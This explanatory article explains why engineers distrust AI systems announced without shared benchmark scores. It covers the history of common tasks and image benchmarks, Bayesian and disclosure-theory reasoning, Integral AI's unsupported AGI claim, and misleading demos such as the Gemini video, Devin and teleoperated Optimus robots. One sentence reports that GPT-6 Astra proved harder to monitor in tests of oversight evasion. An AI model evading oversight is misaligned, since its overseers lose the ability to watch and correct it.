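# Why AI systems presented without standard benchmark results meet skepticism, and what evidence engineers expect

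## How shared tests became the usual proof that an AI system works

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A shared test, or standard benchmark, is one that many independent groups run, so anyone can compare their scores. Since the late 1980s, a good score on a shared test has been the usual evidence that a new AI system works, and engineers tend to discount the makers' claims about a system that has no such score. This skepticism grew out of a period when researchers promised a great deal but had no agreed way to show what they had delivered.

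### The basic terms

A developer building a junk mail filter might start with 1,000 messages that people have already labelled as junk or ordinary mail. The developer gives the program 800 of them with their labels, called the training data, and the program adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the labels. The other 200, called the held-out test set, are kept from the program until it is finished. They show whether the program has merely memorised the training data, since a filter that stored all 800 messages word for word would be perfect on those and useless on new mail. If the finished filter gets 190 of the 200 right, its accuracy is 95% and its error rate, the share it gets wrong, is 5%.

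Whether 95% accuracy is good depends on the mix of messages in the test, which the score doesn't show. If 180 of the 200 test messages are ordinary mail, a rule that lets everything through catches no junk but still scores 90%. That rule is a baseline, an existing method that the developer runs on the same test for comparison. The filter makes half as many mistakes as the baseline, 10 instead of 20, which is decent but less impressive than "95% accurate" suggests.

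If the developer now publishes the messages, the split and the scoring rule, and rival groups run their own filters on them, the collection becomes a shared test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of such a benchmark: a precisely stated problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a performance measure, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries.

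### Pierce's letter and the common task

Few early AI researchers worked this way. Bill Highleyman was an exception. He set out many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. More often, researchers made promises. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work had strong backing from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, assigned a group of students to build a large part of an artificial visual system in one summer. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this as typical of a time when researchers expected to solve translation or object recognition within months or years and fell far short.

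The best-known attack on such claims concerned speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In its opening lines, which the slides in IEEE's *Speech Rec* (2021) reproduce, Pierce wrote that the field had "glamor" and funds, but that the results "have been less glamorous".

The speech researcher Sadaoki Furui summarises Pierce's reasoning in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), an article that borrows the letter's title. Pierce argued that people hear rather little of what they think they hear and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot, because the native speaker is constantly guessing the words. A machine would therefore need something like a native speaker's intelligence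 and knowledge of the language before it could recognise speech in general.

That complaint about feasibility is out of date, since software now routinely transcribes everyday speech. Pierce's complaint about method has held up better. In Furui's summary, Pierce held that the field had spent large sums and much time without gaining any basic, clear or certain knowledge, and that its workers were collecting experiences when they should have been doing experiments. An engineer who gets a machine to recognise some words in their own laboratory, with a speaker they chose, has had an experience rather than done an experiment, because nobody elsewhere can check the result or tell whether next year's machine is better. Bell Labs stopped its speech-recognition research in response to the criticism. The work resumed only some years later, when a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company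 NTT took it up again.

After cuts in government funding and many disappointments, DARPA's staff had to decide whether the research projects they funded were making progress at all. Mark Liberman (2011), a computational linguist, wrote in the abstract of a talk at that year's meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that DARPA had organised most of its speech and language research since 1987 around "common task" problems, with formal and quantitative evaluation. He wrote that the practice began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Narayanan (2024), in *Pre-read*, a course note on benchmarks, also traces it to a credibility crisis in language technology.

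In a shared test, the sponsor defines a concrete problem, such as turning recorded speech into text, and gives every team the same data to build with. The sponsor then scores every team's system with the same measure, on other data that no team has seen. This guards against fraud, and against the more common problem of self-deception, because the builders do not choose the questions, know the answers or score their own systems.

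Shared testing also had benefits that had little to do with fraud. Liberman came to think that its most important effects might be lowering barriers to entry and speeding up communication between scientists. The word "benchmark" came from computer hardware, where buyers used standard measurements to choose between machines. *More than Marketing* (2024), a study of how practitioners use AI benchmarks, traces the word's move into language processing in the 1980s through work at IBM and DARPA. The study cites the speech researcher Kenneth Church on how the new evaluations changed daily work. Instead of waiting for an occasional formal assessment, researchers could alter their system, score it, keep the change if the score rose and try another, a routine that Church calls hill climbing.

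Some researchers disliked these shared evaluations. A former DARPA programme manager, in *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), reports the view that they rigidly constrain researchers and push them towards small, safe improvements, and adds that some of the agency's directors used them to micromanage. The manager ran evaluations as community-wide competitions where every team funded by the agency had to appear and present its results. By this account, most directors would ask to see a built-in evaluation before approving a programme.

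Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, adopted shared tests at about the same time. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) say the field had recognised that it needed a more rigorous way to measure progress on concrete tasks. David Aha, then a graduate student, created a repository at the University of California, Irvine, from which anyone could download datasets. Unlike DARPA, machine-learning researchers put the test data on the internet for everyone, despite statisticians' advice to lock it in a vault, as Moritz Hardt (2025) puts it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

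### Three image tests

The rest of the field modeled its tests on collections of images, three of which are often cited.

MNIST is the oldest and easiest of the three. Its images are small grey pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, and the program has to name the digit. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges list 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and recommend the collection to people who want to try out a method without spending much effort on preparing data. Random guessing gets about 10% right. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, or about 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and researchers regard the test as solved. A high MNIST score is therefore weak evidence for a system today, though a low one would be alarming.

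CIFAR-10 uses photographs instead of digits. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected them at the University of Toronto. The test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so the lazy trick from the email example fails, and a program that always answers "cat" scores 10%. In a typical use of the set, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) tested whether one extra processing step helped. A small network got 13% of the test images wrong without the step and 11% wrong with it, which is 200 fewer mistakes on the same photographs with nothing else changed.

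ImageNet is much larger. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, set out to collect pictures of nearly every kind of object that has a name. Li and the graduate student Jia Deng first planned to pay undergraduates to pick and label the images, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. They instead hired online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who finished in two years. The full collection has about 14 million images, but an ImageNet score usually means a result on a smaller set used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set. The 2012 version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking and tuning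 a system during development, and 100,000 test images.

The organisers kept the test labels secret. Each team ran its system on the 100,000 test images and sent the answers to the organisers' server for scoring, much as in DARPA's common tasks. Each image has only one official label, but a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and it would be unfair to penalise a program for naming the apple. The rule therefore lets a program offer five labels per image and counts the answer as correct if the official label is among them. The top-5 error rate is the share of test images for which none of the five labels matches the official one. Five random guesses per image would give an error rate of 99.5%.

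The organisers also tested people on the task. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0%, largely from overlooking the right class in the list of a thousand. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, which people find difficult to tell apart.

### The 2012 competition

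In the competition's first two years, the winning error rate fell only from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and Li began to wonder whether the effort had failed. The winning teams chose by hand which visual features a program should look for, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those features.

Neural networks, which learn their own features by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units, were out of favour. They had read handwriting well in the 1990s but then disappointed on larger pictures. Most vision researchers believed that people who understood the task had to design a vision system carefully. In a prologue to the 2017 reissue of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had helped to make MNIST, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a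 vision system. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher who shared these doubts, told Hinton that changing the community's mind would take results on the real-world datasets its members used. MNIST and CIFAR would not be enough, because vision researchers thought of them as toys.

Hinton's group entered the 2012 competition under the name SuperVision, with a network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million adjustable values and took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. Its top-5 error on the 100,000 test images was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features.

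The winning figure combined seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures from outside the competition's training set. With the supplied data alone, an average of five networks had an error of 16.4%, and a single network 18.2%. The winning figure therefore slightly overstates the method's performance, but this matters little because even the single network was eight percentage points ahead of the next team. The runner-up had done no better than the previous year's winner. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, but nothing suggests that the older approach was about to improve sharply on its own.

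Krizhevsky presented the result that October to a packed room of vision researchers in Florence. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Understanding AI quotes, LeCun stood up and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision, adding "This is proof". LeCun hardly needed persuading, but the doubters still had reasonable questions about whether the result was fragile and whether it would carry over from naming the main object in a picture to finding every object in it. They could check for themselves because the data was available and the Toronto group had released its code. Within a year or two, other laboratories had got neural networks to work on both tasks. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 competition drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep neural networks. The winning error fell to 11.7% that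 year, to 6.7% in 2014 and to 3.57% in 2015.

ImageNet deserves part of the credit as training data, since a network of that size could not have learned much from the smaller collections. But vision researchers changed their minds quickly in large part because of the form of the evidence. Hinton and LeCun had argued for neural networks for decades and had persuaded few people in vision. In 2012 their opponents did not have to accept any theory about why the networks worked. They could see that the Toronto group's network had achieved a score their own best methods had failed to reach, on pictures whose labels the group had never seen.

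After that, beating the best existing score became the normal way to justify a new idea in machine learning, and the practice spread to other sciences. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The program had become known for far outscoring every earlier method in CASP, a prediction contest that began in 1994. Shared tests have weaknesses, some of them serious, and developers of a few image systems have argued that the standard picture collections were the wrong test for their systems.

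When developers say only that their system works, readers don't know what it was tested on, how an older method would have done on the same material, or whether anyone else would get the same result. A shared test gives every system the same questions, comes with a known baseline, and lets other people check a result by rerunning the test.

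## Why a missing score counts against a system

Without a score to check, an engineer has reason not to accept a bold claim yet. Many engineers go further and treat the missing score as evidence against the claim. They reason that the developer could have published a score, and that developers with poor scores have more reason to withhold them. This inference is fair, but its strength varies a great deal, depending mostly on how easily a good system could have earned a score.

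### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Here the evidence is the missing score, and the probability is that the system does roughly what its developer says it does. The figures in this example are invented.

Imagine 1,000 announcements of new AI systems, of which 300 are sound. Suppose that 80% of the developers with sound claims publish a score on a standard test, and that only 20% of those with unsound claims do. (The lower figure isn't zero because a developer can report a genuine score and still claim far more than it supports.) Then 240 sound announcements and 140 unsound ones come with a score, while 60 sound ones and 560 unsound ones come without. A reader who picks up one of the 620 announcements without a score has a 60 in 620 chance of holding a sound one. Written as a formula:

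0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

The missing score lowers the probability that the announcement is sound from 30% to about 10%. A published score would have raised it to 63%, since 240 of the 380 announcements with scores are sound.

The result is different in a field with no suitable test. For example, the developers might all sell programs that plan the work of hospital cleaning staff, while the nearest shared test is about delivery routes. Few of them would bother with it, however good their programs were. If 20% of those with sound claims publish a score anyway, and 10% of the others do, then 240 sound announcements and 630 unsound ones come without a score. The chance that one of these is sound is 240 in 870, or about 28%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the missing score.

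In the first case, a missing score is four times as common among unsound claims as among sound ones (80% against 20%), so the odds that the claim is sound fall to a quarter of what they were. In the second, it is only slightly more common among unsound claims (90% against 80%), so the odds hardly change. How much weight a missing score deserves therefore depends on how often a developer with a good system of this type would have published one.

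The result also depends on the starting figure. If the reader trusts the developer enough to start at 70%, a missing score in the first field lowers the probability to about 37%, which is a large drop but leaves the claim well worth a look. It is easy to count the missing score twice, by starting with a low figure because announcements without scores usually disappoint and then lowering it again because this one has no score. To avoid this, the 30% has to be the share of sound claims among all announcements, with and without scores.

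In the first field, a fifth of the sound systems (60 of 300) are announced without benchmark scores, so a reader who ignores all such announcements will miss them.

### Why developers with good results should publish

The 80% and 20% were made up, but a well-known argument in economics gives a reason to expect a gap of that sort, and in its pure form it implies the widest possible gap. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman in an article on warranties and on what sellers reveal about the quality of their products. In this argument, the seller knows how good the product is and the buyer doesn't. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can verify the proof.

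Suppose five developers have systems that solve 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of the 100 tasks on some test. Customers know these five scores, but not which developer's system earned which. Each developer wants customers to think as highly of its system as possible.

Suppose customers know that five systems score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a benchmark, but not which system has which score. If no developer publishes, customers can only assume that each system is average, which is 60. The developer whose system scores 100 therefore does better by publishing. Customers then know that the other four average 50, so the developer with the 80 publishes too. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with the 60 publishes. The last two average 30. Although 40 is a poor score, the developer with the 40 also publishes, because customers would otherwise assume 30. Only the system that scores 20 is left,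 and customers can infer its score without seeing it.

Economists call this unravelling. It implies that customers should treat a seller who discloses nothing as the worst seller, and that mediocre developers will publish mediocre scores because publishing nothing would be worse for them.

### What the argument needs

Few markets unravel all the way, because the argument assumes several things that often fail.

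The unravelling argument assumes that testing and publishing are free. Suppose they cost each developer the equivalent of 25 points of reputation. The developer who scored 100 still publishes, because the remaining 75 is more than the overall average of 60. The developer who scored 80 also publishes, netting 55 against an average of 50 for those still silent. The developer who scored 60 would net only 35 by publishing and can get 40 by staying silent. Unravelling stops there, and customers should treat a silent system as a 40, the average of the bottom three, since it may be any of them.

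Testing an AI system sometimes costs very little. ARC-AGI-3 is a shared test made of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. *Tycho* (2026), a paper on a system built for it, cites a public scorecard by a developer named P. Gowtham, which shows a score of 100 on the benchmark's public games, in 7,645 actions, at a self-reported cost of $728. Preparing a system for a test also takes staff time, and testing a robot that has to repeat a physical task hundreds of times will cost far more. But for software that can play a game, a company that can pay for a press release can usually pay for the test.

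A second assumption is that a published score reveals only how good the system is. A developer may have promised a customer confidentiality, or may not want rivals to learn that such a system is possible. These are good reasons to withhold a score for a system nobody has heard of, but weak ones once the developer has announced the system and boasted about it, because a score alone reveals very little about how a system works. Secrecy can still be a real obstacle if the test's organisers insist on receiving the system itself, or if the developer would have to send the system's answers to an outside server.

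For a missing score to count against a system, customers must also accept some test as proof. This condition separated the two invented fields above. Developers of unusual systems sometimes argue that existing tests are unfair to new methods. Readers can partly check this argument by looking at whether other groups with similar systems have found a test they were willing to take.

Some developers publish no score because they have never run the test. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels, and one of each pair has never run it. The five untested systems average 60. If the developers who scored 20 and 40 also publish nothing, the seven systems without published scores average about 51. A developer who scored 40 therefore gains by not publishing, while one who scored 60 still does better to publish. Customers who understand this should think only a little worse of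 a system without a published score than of a typical one.

The excuse that a system has not been tested yet gets weaker with time, since the developer can run the test. A developer who has not measured the system may be honest, but has no more grounds than anyone else for calling it the best in the world.

Finally, customers have to notice that a score is missing and infer that it is probably poor. If they don't, developers with poor scores have no reason to publish them.

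### Whether people draw the conclusion

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a game similar to the example of the five developers. One player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to the other player, the receiver, or leave it blank, but cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for more accurate guesses, while senders earn more for higher guesses, whatever the true number is. If everyone reasoned as in the theory, senders would reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers would answer a blank by guessing 1.

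The players did not go nearly that far. Senders revealed the good numbers and withheld the bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld.

The experimenters also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and their predictions correlated closely with how much they withheld. Withholding was a sensible response to lenient receivers. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 whenever a number is withheld, a sender gains by hiding a 2 but not a 3. The hidden numbers are then all 1s and 2s, and their average of 1.5 is a full point below the receivers' guess. The receivers' guesses also correlated closely with their own stated beliefs, so it is likely that many of them really did believe the hidden numbers were higher than they were, rather than guessing carelessly.

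Jin and colleagues found that many receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", a condition that probably matters for AI. An engineer who has tried a dozen products after reading their makers' announcements has had a good deal of feedback about what a missing score tends to mean. A journalist or an investor may never find out whether last year's claim was true, because most such claims are forgotten before anyone checks them. That would explain why engineers are harder to impress than other readers, although the experiment did not compare the two groups.

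The laboratory game also made skepticism easier than it is in real life, because every receiver knew that the sender had the number and could reveal it for free. Readers of a product announcement seldom know whether a score exists at all, so some of their leniency is reasonable. A VoxEU column on the research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### Integral AI's announcement

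An unusually clear example came in December 2025, when Integral AI, a small company that Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi founded in 2021 after working at Google, announced that it had successfully tested what it called the world's first "AGI-capable model". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. No generally accepted test for it exists, so the company chose three criteria of its own. The system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without ready-made data or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person would need to learn the same skill.

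These are sensible goals, and anyone could measure progress toward them, but Integral AI published no measurements. Its announcement mentions robots that learned new skills in real-world environments without human supervision, but gives no number of robots, list of skills, success rate or comparison with an existing method.

RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025), an article on a minor robotics site, reports that the system met the three criteria in a closed test environment. It describes two demonstrations. In the first, the system played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game in which one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. Tarifi claims that it learned the rules from scratch and reached a professional standard. The second was a planning and logistics project for Honda's research arm. RoboHorizon is enthusiastic about the company's vision, but notes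 that outside scientists have not verified the results and that the company itself set the criteria it claims to have met.

Nikola Danaylov, a podcaster who interviewed Tarifi that month, was more impressed. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), he wrote of "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived". The page explains how the system is supposed to compress what it learns into concepts "instead of cramming benchmarks", but it contains no figures.

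The company appears not to have published any since. In March 2026 it had 15 staff, had raised $5.5 million and was seeking about $10 million more, according to The Star's *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. It planned to launch a model called Genesis later that year, but by early December 2026 no release, paper or test score seems to have followed. The March story is also hard to reconcile with the earlier December announcement. It describes the company's next step as having a person ask a robot to make a coffee and the robot teach itself how, which sounds a lot like what the robots had supposedly been doing already.

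Neither money nor secrecy is much of an excuse for the missing score here. A run on a shared test that costs a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars is a small expense next to $5.5 million, though a team of 15 does have to be careful with its time. Tarifi has also talked at length in public about how the system works, and a success rate would disclose less than those interviews did.

A fitting test plainly exists for the puzzle. Researchers have public collections of Sokoban levels, including a large one that the AI laboratory DeepMind released in 2018, and Integral AI could have stated how many levels its system solved. For learning in unfamiliar surroundings, there is now ARC-AGI-3, although the $728 scorecard dates from August 2026 and so is more relevant to the company's later silence than to the original announcement. Integral AI also can't easily argue that its approach is too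 unusual for such a test. It says it builds world models, systems that form an internal simulation of their surroundings and use it to plan, and *Tycho* describes a world-model system too.

Robots are harder to test than game players, but shared tests for them exist too. NVIDIA publishes a leaderboard called RoboLab that compares robot-control models on the same tasks, and it reports that the rankings correlate strongly with those from a separate benchmark that uses real robots. Scores are often low, and NVIDIA publishes them even for its own models. Its GR00T N1.6 is in 19th place, with 42 successes in 420 attempts (10%). NVIDIA is currently revising how it accepts submissions, so a newcomer might have to wait for a place.

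A missing benchmark score counts least against the system on energy, because no standard test compares how much energy a machine and a person use to learn a skill. But the company could still have given its own figure. A person at rest uses roughly 100 watts, so 50 hours of practice takes about 5 kilowatt-hours, or only about 1 if one counts the brain alone. A graphics processor drawing 700 watts uses 5 kilowatt-hours in about seven hours. To check its system against this criterion, the company would have had to measure the system's energy use and choose how to count the person's, and it reports neither.

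Integral AI may have shown more to potential business partners. The Star reports that it has worked with the car-parts maker Denso since 2021 and was in early discussions with Toyota, Sony, Honda and Nissan. Manufacturers can ask for private trials, and a company that sells to a handful of them has less need to convince the public. The Denso work is some evidence of competence, since Denso would be unlikely to keep paying for something useless for five years. But that work involved helping robots learn by watching demonstrations, which falls far short of robots that teach themselves.

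A company can publish benchmark scores alongside a grand claim. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the line "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI measured its own model, and one can doubt that solving such problems amounts to general intelligence, but a skeptic knows which tests to examine and which other systems have taken them. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, an unfavorable result.

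Integral AI's missing scores are a fairly small part of the reason to doubt that it built the first AGI-capable system, because the claim was already improbable for a company of its size. A reader should have started below 30%, and for one who started at 1%, missing scores as damaging as those in the first invented field would lower that to about a quarter of 1%. The reader would disbelieve the claim either way. The missing scores matter more for the modest claims within it, such as the claim that the system taught itself to play Sokoban well. A capable small team might really have done that, and Integral AI could support the claim by publishing how many levels of a public collection its system solves.

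## What a demonstration shows and what it hides

Integral AI published no scores, but it described two demonstrations, the Sokoban game and the project for Honda. A demonstration shows a system doing selected tasks, live or on video, without measuring its success rate. Companies like demonstrations because anyone can understand a robot folding a shirt. Engineers give them much less weight, mainly because even a poor system can produce a good video.

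An honest demonstration proves that the system produced the output at least once, under the conditions shown. That is very useful when people doubt that the task is possible. Before any machine had folded a shirt, one genuine film of a machine doing it would have settled the question. Some outputs also need to be produced only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the formally verified AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Once a computer has checked a proof, the number of failed attempts before it doesn't matter. But a household has shirts to fold every week, so the buyer of a robot wants to know how often it will fail.

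### How good a system must be to make a good video

Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly one time in five. Its developer films ten attempts and publishes the best. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one good take is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A much better robot, which succeeds nine times in ten, will almost certainly yield a good take as well, and the two films will look alike. Take a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot is the good one and a 70% chance that it is the poor one. By Bayes' rule, the film should raise the 30% only to

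0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.89) ≈ 0.32

If the developer had instead announced a single attempt in advance and broadcast whatever happened, a success would have raised it to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

A video of a system folding a shirt looks the same whether the system succeeded on its first attempt or after many failures that the developer discarded. The video almost never shows how many attempts the developer made.

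Several successes in a row are better evidence, though weaker than most people expect. Suppose a robot folds five shirts out of five, with no discarded attempts. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05. Statisticians call 55% the lower limit at 95% confidence for the robot's success rate.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for longer runs. If a system fails a fraction f of the time, the chance of n tries without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, so f ≈ 3/n. After 100 tries without a failure, one can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that a robot breaks fewer than one plate in 1,000, its developer needs about 3,000 plates in a row without a breakage. The rule is rough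 for short runs (for five tries it gives 60%, when the exact figure is 45%), but it is good enough from about 30 tries. It assumes that the tries are independent and take place under conditions like those the reader cares about.

Most useful work consists of many steps, and small failure rates compound. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. A company that films the steps separately can show 20 nearly flawless clips of a robot that fails at the whole job about two times in three.

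This arithmetic can also work in a developer's favour. If the robot completes all 20 steps in one unbroken run at the first attempt, we can be 95% confident that the average step succeeds at least 86% of the time (0.05 to the power 1/20). If the run was the best of ten, the bound is still about 77%. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, therefore gave stronger evidence than the usual clip when it showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the run involved no resets and no human intervention.

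### One try against sixteen

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that, for example, change the names or rearrange the picture. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a group's four questions four times.

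The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They were right on all 16 tries 86% of the time on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get at least one of the 16 right, which is the closest of the three measures to what a developer needs for a good demonstration.

| Model | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
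|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Someone who picked the best of 16 answers for a highlight reel could make the first and last of these models look almost equally good. (Opus would gain about four points in the last column if its refusals to answer, which the researchers counted as failures, had been correct answers.)

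If tries were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 60% of the time. The top five models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and would be right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only on some tries. Someone making a video would hide the first kind by choosing a different question and the second by asking again.

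These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are in ordinary use, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People working without calculators also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right in one try. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its model Gemini with a video that drew 1.6 million views on YouTube. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video showed an AI responding in real time to a person's speech and to what a camera saw. Viewers naturally concluded that Gemini could hold a spoken conversation about what it saw.

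Google filmed a pair of hands for the video, then gave the model still frames from the footage along with typed questions, so the model was not doing what the video appeared to show. According to Assembly, a manufacturing magazine that summarised Bloomberg's reporting, the makers then edited together the successful responses.

Google had disclosed part of this from the start. TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* points out that the video's YouTube description mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers. But someone who read that would still have thought the model was watching and listening, only with slower and longer answers. A blog post that Google published the same day was more accurate. In one scene of the video, the model appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent hand movements. In the blog post, someone has chosen three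 still pictures of the hand positions, shown them to the model together, and typed a question with the hint that it's a game. That is a much easier problem, because a person has already picked out the moments that matter.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" but acknowledged that Google had shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Her claim is true in the narrow sense that Gemini produced the answers. The video showed that the model could interpret well-chosen pictures, which was impressive enough in 2023. AI products that can talk about live camera video reached the public over the next year and a half or so. The video therefore fairly represented where the technology was going, but it was misleading about what Google had at the time.

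### Devin and the freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it described as a fully autonomous software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin completing a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, by installing and running a machine-learning project without human help. Many viewers inferred that Devin could earn money as a programmer.

Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video in detail the following month and raised several objections. The customer had asked for instructions on how to run the software on a rented cloud server, and Devin hadn't produced them. Some of the errors Devin was shown fixing were in files it had created. The timestamps on the screen suggested that Devin's work had taken many hours, while Brown did the job in well under one. Cognition had also picked this job out of the many on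 offer. These objections didn't make the recording false, since Devin did get the software running, but that was not quite what the customer wanted, and most viewers had no reason to read the original request.

Cognition had also published a benchmark score, which turned out to be the better guide. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. This was about three times the previous best, but Devin still failed on about six problems out of seven.

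For most of 2024, only a small group could use Devin, so other engineers had to judge it mainly from Cognition's own material. When it went on general sale that December, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave it ten varied tasks. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports one complete success, on the simplest task, and one partial success, at a total cost of $212. Ten tasks are too few to pin down a success rate, but the result fits Cognition's score well, since a system that succeeds one time in seven would complete at most one of ten tasks more often than not. Answer.AI, an AI research company, tried Devin on about 20 tasks over a month. Its report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), calls the early demos "compelling", but the team was disappointed with the product.

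The Liquid AI engineer didn't cancel the subscription, though. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) explains that the tool became useful once the user expected it to do 30% to 50% of a task and divided up the work accordingly. Cognition later reported, in its performance review of Devin for 2025, that programmers were accepting twice as large a share of its proposed code changes as a year before. Coding agents have since improved too much for these trials to indicate what Devin can do now, but the trials do show how far a success chosen for a demonstration was from the typical result in 2024.

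### Robots with human operators

A video of a robot can mislead in a way that a video of a chatbot seldom does, because the robot may be teleoperated. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The robot's movements are real, but the operator decides what it does, and viewers can rarely tell.

Tesla showed its humanoid robot Optimus to guests at an event near Los Angeles in October 2024. The robots walked among the crowd, chatted and served drinks. Fortune (2024) quoted John Stringer, who founded a Tesla owners' club, as saying "Crazy, I'm talking to a robot," but he was very likely talking to a person. In a clip in Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*, another guest asks a robot behind the bar about remote control, and the voice replies that it is "assisted by a human" and not yet fully autonomous.

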